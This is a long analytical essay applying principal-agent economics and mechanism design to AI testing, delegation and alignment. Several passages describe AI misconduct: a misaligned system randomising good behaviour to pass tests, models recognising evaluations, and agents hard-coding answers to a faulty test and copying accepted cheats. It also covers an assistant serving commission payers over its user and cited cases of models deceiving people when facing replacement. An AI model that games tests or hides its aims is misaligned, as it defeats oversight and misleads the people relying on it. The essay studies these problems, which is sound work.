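Now suppose the principal can make the tests look exactly like the real task, and either resets the system after each test or runs a separate copy for each. The system knows the rules, including the number of tests, but can't tell whether its current task is the first test, the last test or the real task. It therefore has to act well with the same probability p every time. Chen and colleagues call this situation imperfect recall, the economists' term for when a player cannot remember its earlier moves or tell which stage it has reached.

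Suppose the principal deploys the system only if it passes every test. The aligned type always acts well. The misaligned type passes all N tests with probability pᴺ. Once in use, it gains R if it acts badly, with probability 1 − p, and loses 1 if it acts well, with probability p. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p] = pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]

If p is 0, the system never gets deployed. If p is 1, the principal always deploys it but it never does what it wants. The best choice is in between, where a small change in p makes no difference to the payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives

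N × R × pᴺ⁻¹ = (N + 1) × (R + 1) × pᴺ

and so

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The second fraction is the highest chance of acting well that the misaligned type will accept, because above that chance it would expect to lose from being in use. The first fraction rises towards 1 as the principal adds tests, since each task is then more likely to be a test.

With R = G = 1 and four tests, p is 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. The misaligned type passes all four with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. If the chance of misalignment is 30%, the principal's expected payoff is

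0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.0256 × (0.4 − 0.6) ≈ 0.698

The principal would get 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by deploying the system without testing. A principal who knew the system's type for certain, and deployed it only if it was aligned, would get 0.7.

| Number of tests | Misaligned type's chance of acting well | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.400 |
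| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11.1% | 0.689 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.56% | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.04% | 0.700 |

Adding tests makes the misaligned type behave better in each test, which helps it hide, but also gives it more chances to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the effect of the extra chances to fail is always stronger than the effect of the better behavior.

The randomness here is part of the system's strategy, unlike the sampling noise discussed earlier. The calculation also assumes that the system keeps to the plan it would have made at the start, which players with imperfect recall do not always do. In a well-known puzzle, a driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway but will not remember whether he has passed the first. When he reaches an exit, he may reason about where he probably is and want to abandon the plan that was best when he set out. Whether this happens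 depends on how a player forms beliefs about its position and evaluates its choices. Chen and colleagues assume that a strategically capable AI would use one of the methods that avoid this inconsistency.

They also leave out what happens after a failed test, although they note that a misaligned system may behave worse if another with similar aims could replace it. Their formula extends easily to this case. Suppose the misaligned type values its successor's prospects at 0.5, so failing a test is worth 0.5 to it instead of 0. With four tests, its chance of acting well falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its chance of passing them all falls to 0.16%. It is easier to catch because failure matters less to it. But a developer who responds by testing one similar system after another may eventually deploy a misaligned one that passed by chance.

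### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

The principal can sometimes do better than screening out misaligned systems. The misaligned type will accept deployment if its probability of acting well is at most R/(R + 1). The principal breaks even on a system it knows to be misaligned if that probability is 1/(G + 1). If R is greater than 1/G, the first limit is higher than the second, and both sides gain from deployment at any probability between them.

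Suppose G is still 1 but R is 4. The misaligned type will now accept acting well up to 80% of the time, and the principal needs only 50%. The principal can run a large number of tests and deploy any system that passes slightly less than 80% of them. A misaligned system will aim just above the cutoff, so the principal ends up using both types. With a 30% chance of misalignment, its expected payoff approaches

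0.7 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.88

This is better than the 0.7 it would get by identifying every misaligned system and rejecting it.

The higher payoff depends on the principal committing to a deployment rule. If a misaligned system acts well 80% of the time, the principal would want to deploy it even after it failed too many tests, and a system that expected this would have no reason to act well. Without commitment, the misaligned type acts well exactly half the time in equilibrium, which makes the principal indifferent between deploying and rejecting it, and the principal gets at most 0.7. Two tests are enough to reach 0.7. The principal deploys a system that passes both tests, deploys with 20% probability a system that passes only the first, and rejects any other.

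Commitment is unnecessary in the earlier case, where R and G are both 1. A failed test proves that the system is misaligned, and a misaligned system acts well only 40% of the time, so the principal would reject it even without a commitment. A system that passes all four tests is almost certainly aligned, so the principal would choose to deploy it.

### An agent that remembers its tests

A principal can also create uncertainty for an agent with a perfect memory by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the principal picks a number from 0 to 4, each equally likely, and deploys the system after that many passes. With R = G = 1, a misaligned system does best to act badly on the first task, because that task might be real and acting well on it would then gain the system nothing. Acting badly succeeds only if the principal picked 0. The principal's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3/5 = 0.64,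 and it approaches 0.7 as the maximum number of tests grows.

The scheme fails if the principal cannot commit to it. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 60%, so that deploying an untested system would lose the principal 0.2 on average, and the random draw is 0. The principal is supposed to deploy the system immediately, but it knows that a misaligned system will act badly on the first task, so it would rather make that task a test and catch the system. A misaligned system that expects this will treat the first task as a test and pass it.

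The same problem arises at every later stage where the system would certainly act badly. After the maximum number of tests, a system that has kept count knows that the next task is real. A misaligned system will have passed every test up to that point, so passing leaves the chance of misalignment at 60%. The principal then refuses to deploy and gets 0. If the chance of misalignment were 30%, the principal would deploy and get 0.4, the same as without tests. Chen and colleagues prove that when the agent remembers and the principal cannot commit, testing is never better than relying on the initial odds.

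With imperfect recall, four tests would give the principal a payoff of about 0.397, even at a 60% chance of misalignment. A misaligned agent cannot tell deployment from a test, so it cannot wait until deployment to behave badly. The principal therefore never has to deploy a system that is certain to act badly if misaligned.

The two uses of memory appear to conflict, since Su wants agents to build up a long record and Chen and colleagues want them not to know where they are. Copying the agent allows both. Chen and colleagues observe that a principal could let an agent work normally for months, pause it, and run many copies from the saved state. Each copy would remember those months of work, and none would know whether its next task was real. This conceals only what has happened since the copies were made. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly simulating a system and altering its memory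 may be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

### How much can the agent find out?

A real system would probably notice some differences between testing and deployment. Chen and colleagues let the agent see clues about its situation and prove that, with commitment, enough tests still screen out almost every misaligned system. The main condition is that every clue also appears in tests, with a probability that stays above some minimum no matter how many tests there are.

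The proof uses the same limit as before. If a misaligned system acted well more than R/(R + 1) of the time after every clue, its expected payoff from being in use would be negative. So there must be at least one clue after which it acts badly at least 1/(R + 1) of the time. If that clue keeps turning up in tests, the system will eventually fail one.

The number of tests needed may be large. Suppose a clue appears in 90% of real tasks but only 1% of tests, and that R and G are both 1. With four tests, the misaligned type does best to act badly only when it sees the clue. It passes all four tests 96% of the time and then acts badly in 90% of real tasks. The principal's expected payoff is about 0.47, not much better than the 0.4 from running no tests. With 100 tests, the misaligned type still passes 37% of the time. With 500, it has to act well sometimes even when it sees the clue, and it passes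 only about 2% of the time. If the clue never appeared in tests, the misaligned type could pass any number of them and still act badly in most real tasks.

### Do models recognise tests?

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to the overview of OpenAI's November 2026 system card, relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so, and expects that later versions will always be aware of them unless OpenAI changes course.

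Researchers often measure this awareness by what a model writes while it reasons, but this measure can mislead. Forkast reports that in tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned less often than a version of GPT-5.5 that it might be in an alignment test. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario it is working on, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

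Recognising a test is not evidence that an agent is misaligned. In the model, the aligned type acts well whether or not it knows that a task is a test, and OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. But a good result is less informative when the agent recognises the test.

These findings contradict the assumption that tests look exactly like real tasks, but they do not rule out the version of the principal-agent model with clues. That version depends on how often a test can pass for real work. How often an AI system mistakes real work for a test also matters, because a misaligned system that suspected tests everywhere would have reason to behave well in real use too. The rate at which a system spots tests is not enough to determine either frequency.

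A principal can try to make its tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. This is easier for routine coding than for rare, high-stakes decisions, which have few past examples to copy. Chen and colleagues say their scheme suits tasks that the principal can simulate and can judge accurately, and that have consequences only in real use. They suspect that economically valuable tasks are often harder to simulate and judge. A long-term business plan, for example, is much harder to check than a mathematical proof.

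In September 2026, OpenAI cautioned in the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The four-test example illustrates how much evaluation awareness can matter. If the initial chance of misalignment is 30%, four passes reduce it to about 1% when the system cannot tell tests from real tasks, but only to about 29% when the system can see the clue that appears in 90% of real tasks and 1% of tests.

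## Who is the principal, and who is the agent?

An AI system usually acts for several principals at once, and serving one well can mean failing another. The economic theory applies almost unchanged when the agent is a company that sells AI services, because a company has costs and wants profits. It applies less well to AI agents that delegate to one another, because they can pick up bad behaviour from each other's work as well as from the incentives they face.

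### One purchase, five delegations

Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant on a language model it rents from a developer, and earns commissions from some shops. A user asks the assistant to buy a certain camera for less than $500. The camera costs $450 at a shop that pays the company a commission and $425 at one that does not. The assistant buys it for $450, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses an example with these prices to show how an assistant can serve the company behind it instead of its user.

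This purchase involves at least five delegations.

| Principal | Agent | Task | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, through its laws | The model's developer | Build a model that is safe for the public | The developer skimps on safety testing |
| The developer | The model | Follow the developer's rules in every product | The model breaks a rule because a customer's instructions conflict with it |
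| The shopping company | The model | Sell products and earn commissions | The model recommends a shop that pays no commission |
| The user | The assistant | Buy the camera cheaply | The assistant ignores the $425 offer |
| The assistant | Other AI agents | Search shops, compare prices and pay | A search agent reports a price that leaves out delivery |

The shopping company would count it as a failure if the assistant sent the user to a shop that pays no commission, even though that is what this user needs. The commission benefited the company, not the assistant, which makes it hard to call the assistant disloyal. In the economic sense, the company is the user's agent, and the assistant is the company's tool.

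In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve without the user's knowledge. They expect the problem to grow if people stop browsing websites themselves, because advertisers may spend money on influencing AI agents instead of people. Users with the skills and data to build their own agents would be less exposed.

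### Common agency

Economists call a situation with one agent and several principals "common agency." Each principal can try to influence the agent in its own favor, so the result depends on who can make the agent an offer and who knows enough to make one.

Suppose the more expensive shop pays $420 wholesale for the camera and can offer a commission of up to $30, while the cheaper shop pays $405 and can offer up to $20. If only the shops bid, the more expensive one wins by offering slightly more than $20. The user then pays $25 too much, and supplying the camera costs $15 more than it would have at the cheaper shop. If the user could also bid, adding a little over $10 to the cheaper shop's $20 would be enough to win, and the user would still save almost $15. But the user cannot do this without knowing about the cheaper offer.

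Having many principals also weakens monitoring. If an audit of the assistant cost $10,000 and saved each of 10,000 users $25, it would be worth $250,000 to them together, but no single user would pay for it. The shops and the company each have much more at stake than any one user, so they have more reason to watch what the assistant recommends.

The developer, the company and the user all give a language model instructions, and when these conflict, its training largely determines which it follows, not bids from the three parties. Phelps and Ranson put a chatbot in this position by telling it to serve both its customer and Shell.

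### Aligned with the operator or with society?

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

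They give an example of each kind of failure. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out applicants' race to avoid bias. The program uses substitutes for race, such as names and addresses, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system works as Mark intended.

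Ted needs better engineering, but that would only help Mark do more harm. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to laws, social norms and other outside pressure to deal with conflicts between an operator and society.

How the camera purchase is classified depends on who counts as the operator. If the shopping company is the operator, the assistant is directly aligned and the user is one of the people it harms. If the user is the operator, the same purchase is a failure of direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system. They acknowledge that these may be different parties, which is usually the case with commercial assistants.

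LaCroix's 2026 account has more room for such cases because it treats the choice of principal as a separate source of misalignment. It places failures along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the system's formal goal is a poor proxy for what the principal wants. The shopping company might measure completed purchases, for example, although many buyers later return the product.
- **Information:** the principal cannot check what the system does. The user cannot see which shops the assistant left out.
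- **Principals:** the people involved want different things. Even a perfect measure of commissions, open for everyone to inspect, would leave the user paying $25 too much.

Progress on one axis can set back progress on another. For example, taking more people's interests into account makes the objective harder to specify. LaCroix also shows how problems on different axes can worsen each other in predictive policing. Arrest records are a poor proxy for crime because they partly measure where the police have been. A system trained on them sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, which produces more arrests there and seems to confirm the prediction. The residents bear most of the harm and have the least power to correct the system.

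LaCroix concludes that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without saying for whom and to what degree. He also proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as models become more general, are deployed more widely, and affect a greater variety of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has one well-defined task and few principals. The hypothesis is plausible but untested, and it leaves out the possibility that more capable models may also be better at working out what each user wants, which would make alignment easier.

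LaCroix's division of principals into two groups is less helpful for the shopping assistant. "Shareholders" create, deploy, profit from or use a system, and "stakeholders" are affected by it. He expects the most serious conflicts to arise between the two groups where they do not overlap, but the conflict over the camera is between the company and the user, who are both shareholders.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common proposal for handling several principals, which is to have the system satisfy their aggregate preferences. If a dollar gained or lost counts equally for everyone, this favours the cheaper camera, because it costs $15 less to supply. But somebody has to choose the weights, and if the shopping company does, it has a reason to give its own commission extra weight.

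### When the agent is a company

The shopping company is also a principal, because it buys text from a model provider. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) examines the temptation, mentioned earlier, for a provider that charges by the token to secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The customer sees only the answers, and a poor answer doesn't prove that the provider switched models, because even the best model sometimes produces one. This is the same hidden-action problem as in the house search, except that the hidden action is the choice of model rather than the level of effort.

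Saig and colleagues propose paying for measured quality. An automated evaluator scores each answer, for example by running tests on code, and the payment depends on the score. If the only scores are pass and fail, the smallest bonus that makes using the better model worthwhile is the familiar c/(p − q), where c is the extra cost of using the better model, and p and q are the pass rates of the better and cheaper models, respectively.

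The formula explains why an easier task can need a more expensive contract. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama, a family of open models for writing code, on two sets of programming problems. The easier set required higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together, which made it harder to tell which model had done the work.

Customers rarely know a provider's costs, so Saig and colleagues also designed contracts that work for any cost difference up to a known limit. This protection raised payments by about 15% in the programming tests. The results come from benchmark scores and estimated energy costs, without any providers taking part, so they show only how a profit-seeking company should respond to such a contract.

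*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (August 2026) adds another hidden choice, the number of tokens to spend on each task. Its agent is a business that can use any publicly available model. Accuracy rises with the number of useful tokens x, but levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k measures how quickly it gets there. The agent receives a share of the result's value and pays for the tokens. If the share is larger, it is worth using more tokens on the same model, and above a certain threshold it is also worth using the better model.

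In one test on mathematics problems, the smaller version of Llama 3.2 could reach 50% accuracy, and the larger one could reach 82% at four times the cost per token. The theory predicted that the agent would switch to the larger version at a share of 37%, and a learning algorithm playing the agent switched at 41%. A principal might pay that much because, on the fitted figures, it would keep more after paying. At a share of 14%, the agent would use the smaller version and get about 43% of the answers right, leaving the principal with the equivalent of 37 points. At 37%, the agent would use the larger version and get about 70% right, leaving the principal with about 45 points.

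The researchers set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels where the agent would have a reason to switch. They also had a much stronger language model make the agent's decisions. It generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens, so the theory only partly predicted its behaviour.

In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, Yoo and Giannetti apply the standard model to alignment. The user is the principal, and the developer is an agent that finds careful ethical training costly. If the developer is indifferent to risk, the user can sell it the job, as the buyer did in the house search. It is hard to see how a camera buyer could make such a deal. One model serves many users, so each has a reason to let the others pay for its ethical training. Harm to people outside the contract would not affect the developer's reward.

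### What agency law adds

An economist would ask what payment would get the company to recommend the cheaper shop. Agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, instead imposes a duty of loyalty. An agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit from its position. In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. A human shopper who chose the $450 offer because of a commission would also have broken this duty.

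Because the duty is general, it fills some of the gaps in incomplete contracts, and the principal doesn't have to foresee every conflict of interest and write a term for it. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training goals for language models (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) do not cover this duty. The shopping assistant could truthfully report that it had found the camera for less than $500 and still have served the wrong party.

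In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt discusses the duty to inform, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal any facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want. The $425 offer is such a fact. This duty is hard to apply to AI because researchers still cannot reliably establish what a model "knows". Kolt also points out that agents must interpret vague instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. An AI agent trained to be uncertain about its principal's goals might ask more often.

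Agency law also protects third parties, whom computer scientists have mostly left out of their models of agents. A shop that deals with an agent may need to know that there is a principal, and who it is, before deciding whether to do business. An agent's mistakes can also affect the other side of a deal, and Riedl and Desai mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed.

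The main objection is that lawmakers designed these duties for people who can be held liable. If a human agent has permission to spend $100 and spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Cheong and colleagues argued that an AI agent has nothing to lose in this way. Kolt doubts that any of the conventional remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and on a huge scale.

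Courts could instead hold the company liable. This would suit the camera case, because the company made the commission deal and has money to lose. It works less well if an assistant harms its user in a way that nobody at the company intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Even then, liability would give the company a reason to test its assistant more carefully. The standard contract model then applies again, with the company as the agent and the cost of testing as its effort.

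### AI agents that delegate to AI agents

To buy the camera, the assistant might send one AI agent to search for offers, another to compare them and a third to pay. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the supervising agent in such a system is a principal in the economic sense, because the agents below it have information it lacks and may have different goals.

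They identify three sources of hidden information. Each agent works from its own limited context, so the supervisor does not automatically see what a search agent has read. The supervisor also cannot tell from a model's parameters how it will behave. Finally, an agent's explanation of a decision may leave out much of the reasoning behind it. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulations in which models facing replacement deceived people or acted against instructions. They recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result. A mechanism combines a decision rule, which limits what can happen, with a transfer rule, which sets payments and penalties.

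The first condition, hidden information, clearly holds, although the information is often easier to recover than it would be with people. A company can record everything its search agent read, but not everything an employee noticed. Whether the second condition, a conflict of goals, holds depends on the model and the situation. The search agent that leaves out the cost of delivery may have misunderstood its task, in which case there is no conflict to resolve.

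Decision rules also seem easier to apply to AI agents than payments. A supervisor can refuse to let the paying agent spend more than $500, whatever that agent is pursuing. Payments require something the agent would work to obtain, and the experiments described earlier found that promised outcomes had little or no effect on the quality of models' work. The supervisor is also an unusual principal because it does not own the camera or pay for it, so its loyalty is open to the same doubts as that of the agents below it.

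### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests how far incentives explain what teams of AI agents do, using a large set of experiments. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the required answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

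When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Someone who tested 16 agents separately would expect about one to cheat. At the rate Vaid found in teams, if one agent's cheat were accepted and the other 15 all saw it, about 14 of them would cheat too.

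Contract theory can explain part of this. An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns of an action it may not have thought of, and learns that the checking system rewards it. If the agent wanted its work accepted, it would then be more likely to cheat. Consistent with this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid merely told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and no such message.

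Other results are harder to explain in this way. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. An agent that responded only to rewards and penalties would have had little reason to copy work that the record marked as rejected.

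Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. Acceptance may act as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The record also supplies a working method, and language models readily imitate examples in their context. Standard principal-agent models leave out the second explanation. Models with several agents usually link them through pay, for instance by comparing their results or sharing a bonus among them. In these models, seeing a colleague's work does not change what an agent does if its pay, options and information about the contract stay the same.

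The copying also spread when nothing was labelled as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

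Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. So what the shopping company lets its agents see of each other's work may matter as much as each agent's reward.

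Some models resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

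Undesired behaviour also seems to have spread between agents outside such experiments, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one incident, agents picked up exploits from a message board that other agents were using. It is unclear how much the board influenced them, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

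## What would an agency theory built for AI contain?

An agency theory built for AI would treat both the agent's aims and its abilities as unknown, and would cover what the agent may do as well as what it receives. The fullest attempt so far, by Bergemann and colleagues, gives clear guidance on when testing an agent is worthwhile. But it assumes the agent weighs the designer's rewards against its own aims, and current language models do this only some of the time.

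### What changes in the standard model

The buyer in the house search knew what the firm wanted, what it could do and what each action cost. The designer in the new theory knows none of this for certain. An agent's "type" consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs, and how well it can find out about the situation it faces. The designer has only a probability for each type. The order of play is as follows:

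1. The designer commits to a mechanism, a rule that turns the agent's report about its type into a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards.
2. The agent, which knows its own type, makes a report.
3. The mechanism recommends a plan, which states what to do for each thing the agent might learn.
4. The agent learns something about the situation and acts.
5. The agent receives whatever the action is worth to it, plus the reward.

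A "report" can be a test score, a request for approval, interview answers or a record from a trial deployment. An AI company that ties a model's release to its test results is therefore running a mechanism.

An AI's designer can make rewards as large as they like and need not spend any money on them, whereas the house buyer had to weigh every extra dollar of bonus. Giving an action a reward of minus infinity prohibits it, so the same mathematics covers both incentives and permissions.

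The designer is limited by what it can measure. If it can observe neither the action nor the situation that made the action right or wrong, rewards are useless. If it can observe both exactly, it can always get what it wants. If it sees only the situation, it can reward accurate forecasts and so learn what the agent knows, but it cannot steer what the agent does. If it sees only the action, it must give the same reward for that action whether it was right or wrong. Most of the paper's examples fit this last case.

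The theory would also assume that an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. The designer therefore has fewer lies to guard against than in the usual models of hidden information, where any type can claim to be any other. This assumption holds only for tests that an agent cannot pass without the ability in question. The coding agent whose "compiler" had memorised the test inputs, for example, faked an ability it did not have.

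### Honesty and obedience

The revelation principle, a standard result that Bergemann and colleagues extend to this setting, makes the search for the best mechanism manageable. A designer could ask an agent any questions and respond to the answers in any way, but loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which the agent does best by reporting its true type and following the recommendation it receives.

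To see why, take any complicated mechanism in which agents answer strategically. The designer could instead ask each agent for its type, work out the answers that type would have given, and carry out the result those answers would have produced. An agent that gained by lying to this simpler mechanism could have gained by answering differently in the original one. The principle narrows the search for a mechanism, but it does not imply that agents are honest or that a good result is possible.

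The designer has to secure honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain from breaking both even when it would not gain from breaking either one alone. Suppose an able agent gets 5 by reporting honestly and following its instructions. After an honest report, the designer blocks a dangerous tool, so disobedience gains the agent nothing. After a report of weakness, the designer leaves the tool unblocked, because weak agents cannot use it. An able agent that feigns weakness gets 3 if it then follows the instructions for weak agents, but 8 if it uses the tool. The remedy is to block the tool after every report, even a report of weakness, where blocking looks pointless.

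The designer cannot block everything except one action, because the right action depends on what the agent learns later. Bergemann and colleagues therefore work out which plans the designer can support with rewards. Roughly, no chain of swapped actions or false reports may leave the agents better off in total. For a problem of finite size, a computer can quickly check whether a given plan meets this condition, but finding the best plan is harder.

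### When is testing worthwhile?

The paper's examples share a simple setting, illustrated here by an invented case. A company lets an AI agent decide how much to spend on each order. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200, and only the agent ever learns what it is. The agent wants to spend b dollars more than the right amount. The company's loss is the square of the error, so an error of $20 is four times as bad as an error of $10. The company can set a spending limit.

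If the company knows b, and b is below $50, the best limit is $200 minus b, because the limit should equal the average right amount in the cases where it binds. For example, an agent that overspends by $40 hits a limit of $160 whenever the right amount is above $120, and the average of the amounts between $120 and $200 is $160.

Suppose there are two equally likely types of agent. Weak agents can spend at most $180 on an order, and able agents at most $200. If weak agents overspend by $40 and able agents by $10, the company wants limits of $160 and $190. An able agent gains nothing by pretending to be weak, since it would get the lower limit. A weak agent would like the higher limit but cannot pass the test. The company therefore does as well as if it knew each agent's type.

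Testing fails if able agents are the more biased ones. The company would like to limit able agents to $160 and let weak agents spend up to their maximum of $180, but an able agent can fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit. Asking agents about their type doesn't help either, so the best the company can do is give every agent the same delegation set (the range of actions the company permits), with a limit of about $171. Its average loss is then 468, compared with 423 if it knew each agent's type and 637 if it set no limit.

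Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, for mechanisms that set an upper limit, testing achieves the full-information result if and only if the limits an informed designer would choose never fall as ability rises. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the designer may have to set one limit for agents of middling ability, but can give the most able agents a higher limit because they can prove that they are able and therefore less biased.

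### Knowing an agent's aims and improving them

A variation on the spending example separates two things that alignment research tries to do. Suppose the agent can now spend any amount, and overspends by either $10 or $40 with equal probability. The company does not know which. With no control, its average loss is

(10² + 40²)/2 = 850

This is the square of the average bias, 25² = 625, plus the variance of the bias, 15² = 225.

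The company could instead attach a penalty to spending. Let a be the amount the agent spends and θ the right amount. With a penalty of 2k points for each dollar, the agent maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2k·a

and so chooses a = θ + b − k. Setting k at 25, the average bias, removes the average error. One type now underspends by $15 and the other overspends by $15, so the average loss is 225, the variance of b.

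Asking the agent how biased it is would not help the company choose the penalty. An agent that wants to spend more loses more from any penalty on spending, so a more biased agent has a stronger preference for a lower penalty. A curved penalty that made the agent less responsive to everything, including its own bias, could reduce the loss to about 177, but not to zero.

If the company knew b, it could set k equal to b and lose nothing. Better training that lowered both biases by $10, to $0 and $30, would not help a company that already adjusts the penalty to the average, because the variance would still be 225. If the company had no way to control the agent, better training would cut its loss from 850 to 450, but learning b would change nothing. Knowing an agent's aims and improving them are therefore separate gains, and the value of each depends on the controls available.

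The paper's second example examines the same question with a spending limit instead of a linear penalty. (A linear reward appears later in the paper, where it cancels a bias already known to whoever sets the reward.) Bergemann and colleagues call a low average bias "mean alignment" and a low variance "interpretability". They prove that, as long as no bias is too large, one common limit does at least as well as any menu of permitted actions. In the spending example, that limit is

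$200 − √(average bias² + variance)

The table gives the average loss under each form of control.

| Amount by which the agent overspends | No control | Penalty set for the average bias | Best common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or $40 | 850 | 225 | 468 |
| Always $25 | 625 | 0 | 417 |
| $0 or $30 | 450 | 225 | 296 |
| Always $15 | 225 | 0 | 180 |

The gains from lowering the agent's average bias and removing the spread add up when there is no control, but with a limit, each makes the other more valuable. Removing the spread saves 51 when the average bias is $25 and 116 when it is $15, because a better-aligned agent gets a looser limit, which makes its unpredictability matter more. The paper describes mean alignment and interpretability as substitutes in choosing the limit but complements in value.

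"Interpretability" is a misleading name for the second quantity, which describes how uniform a training method's agents are. Inspecting a finished agent may reveal whether it overspends by $0 or $30, but does not make it overspend by $15 instead. If the company could inspect each agent and set its limit accordingly, the company's loss would fall by only 26, from 296 to 270. For agents that overspend by $10 or $40, inspection would reduce the loss by 51. On these figures, inspection becomes less valuable as average alignment improves, whereas the paper finds that uniformity becomes more valuable.

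The choice of control also affects which training method is best. In one of the paper's illustrations, methods that lower the average bias also make agents less predictable. In terms of the spending example, a company with no controls would choose a method that left an average bias of about $31, with a spread of about $11 either side. A company that could set the best limit would accept a spread of about $20 to bring the average down to $28, because the limit restrains the most biased agents.

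### Contracts that assume less

The designer in these examples still knows which actions are possible and how likely each bias is. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) partly answers Carlier and Davidson's objection that the principal in most agency models knows every action open to the agent. Carroll's principal knows only some of the agent's actions, can't assign probabilities to what else the agent might be able to do, and judges each contract by its worst case. Carroll proves that a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output, gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff.

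Suppose the contract pays the agent one-third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would give the agent an expected payoff of $400. The agent will choose a different action only if it expects at least $400 from that one too. The principal keeps two dollars for every dollar it pays the agent, so it can expect at least $800 whichever action the agent chooses.

The house search shows what this protection costs. In the version where an idle firm never finds a house, the cheapest contract pays a bonus of 12.5, and the buyer expects to keep 70. But this bonus only just covers the cost of a serious search, so if the firm discovers a free trick that finds a house one time in a thousand, it will switch to the trick. The contract therefore guarantees the buyer nothing.

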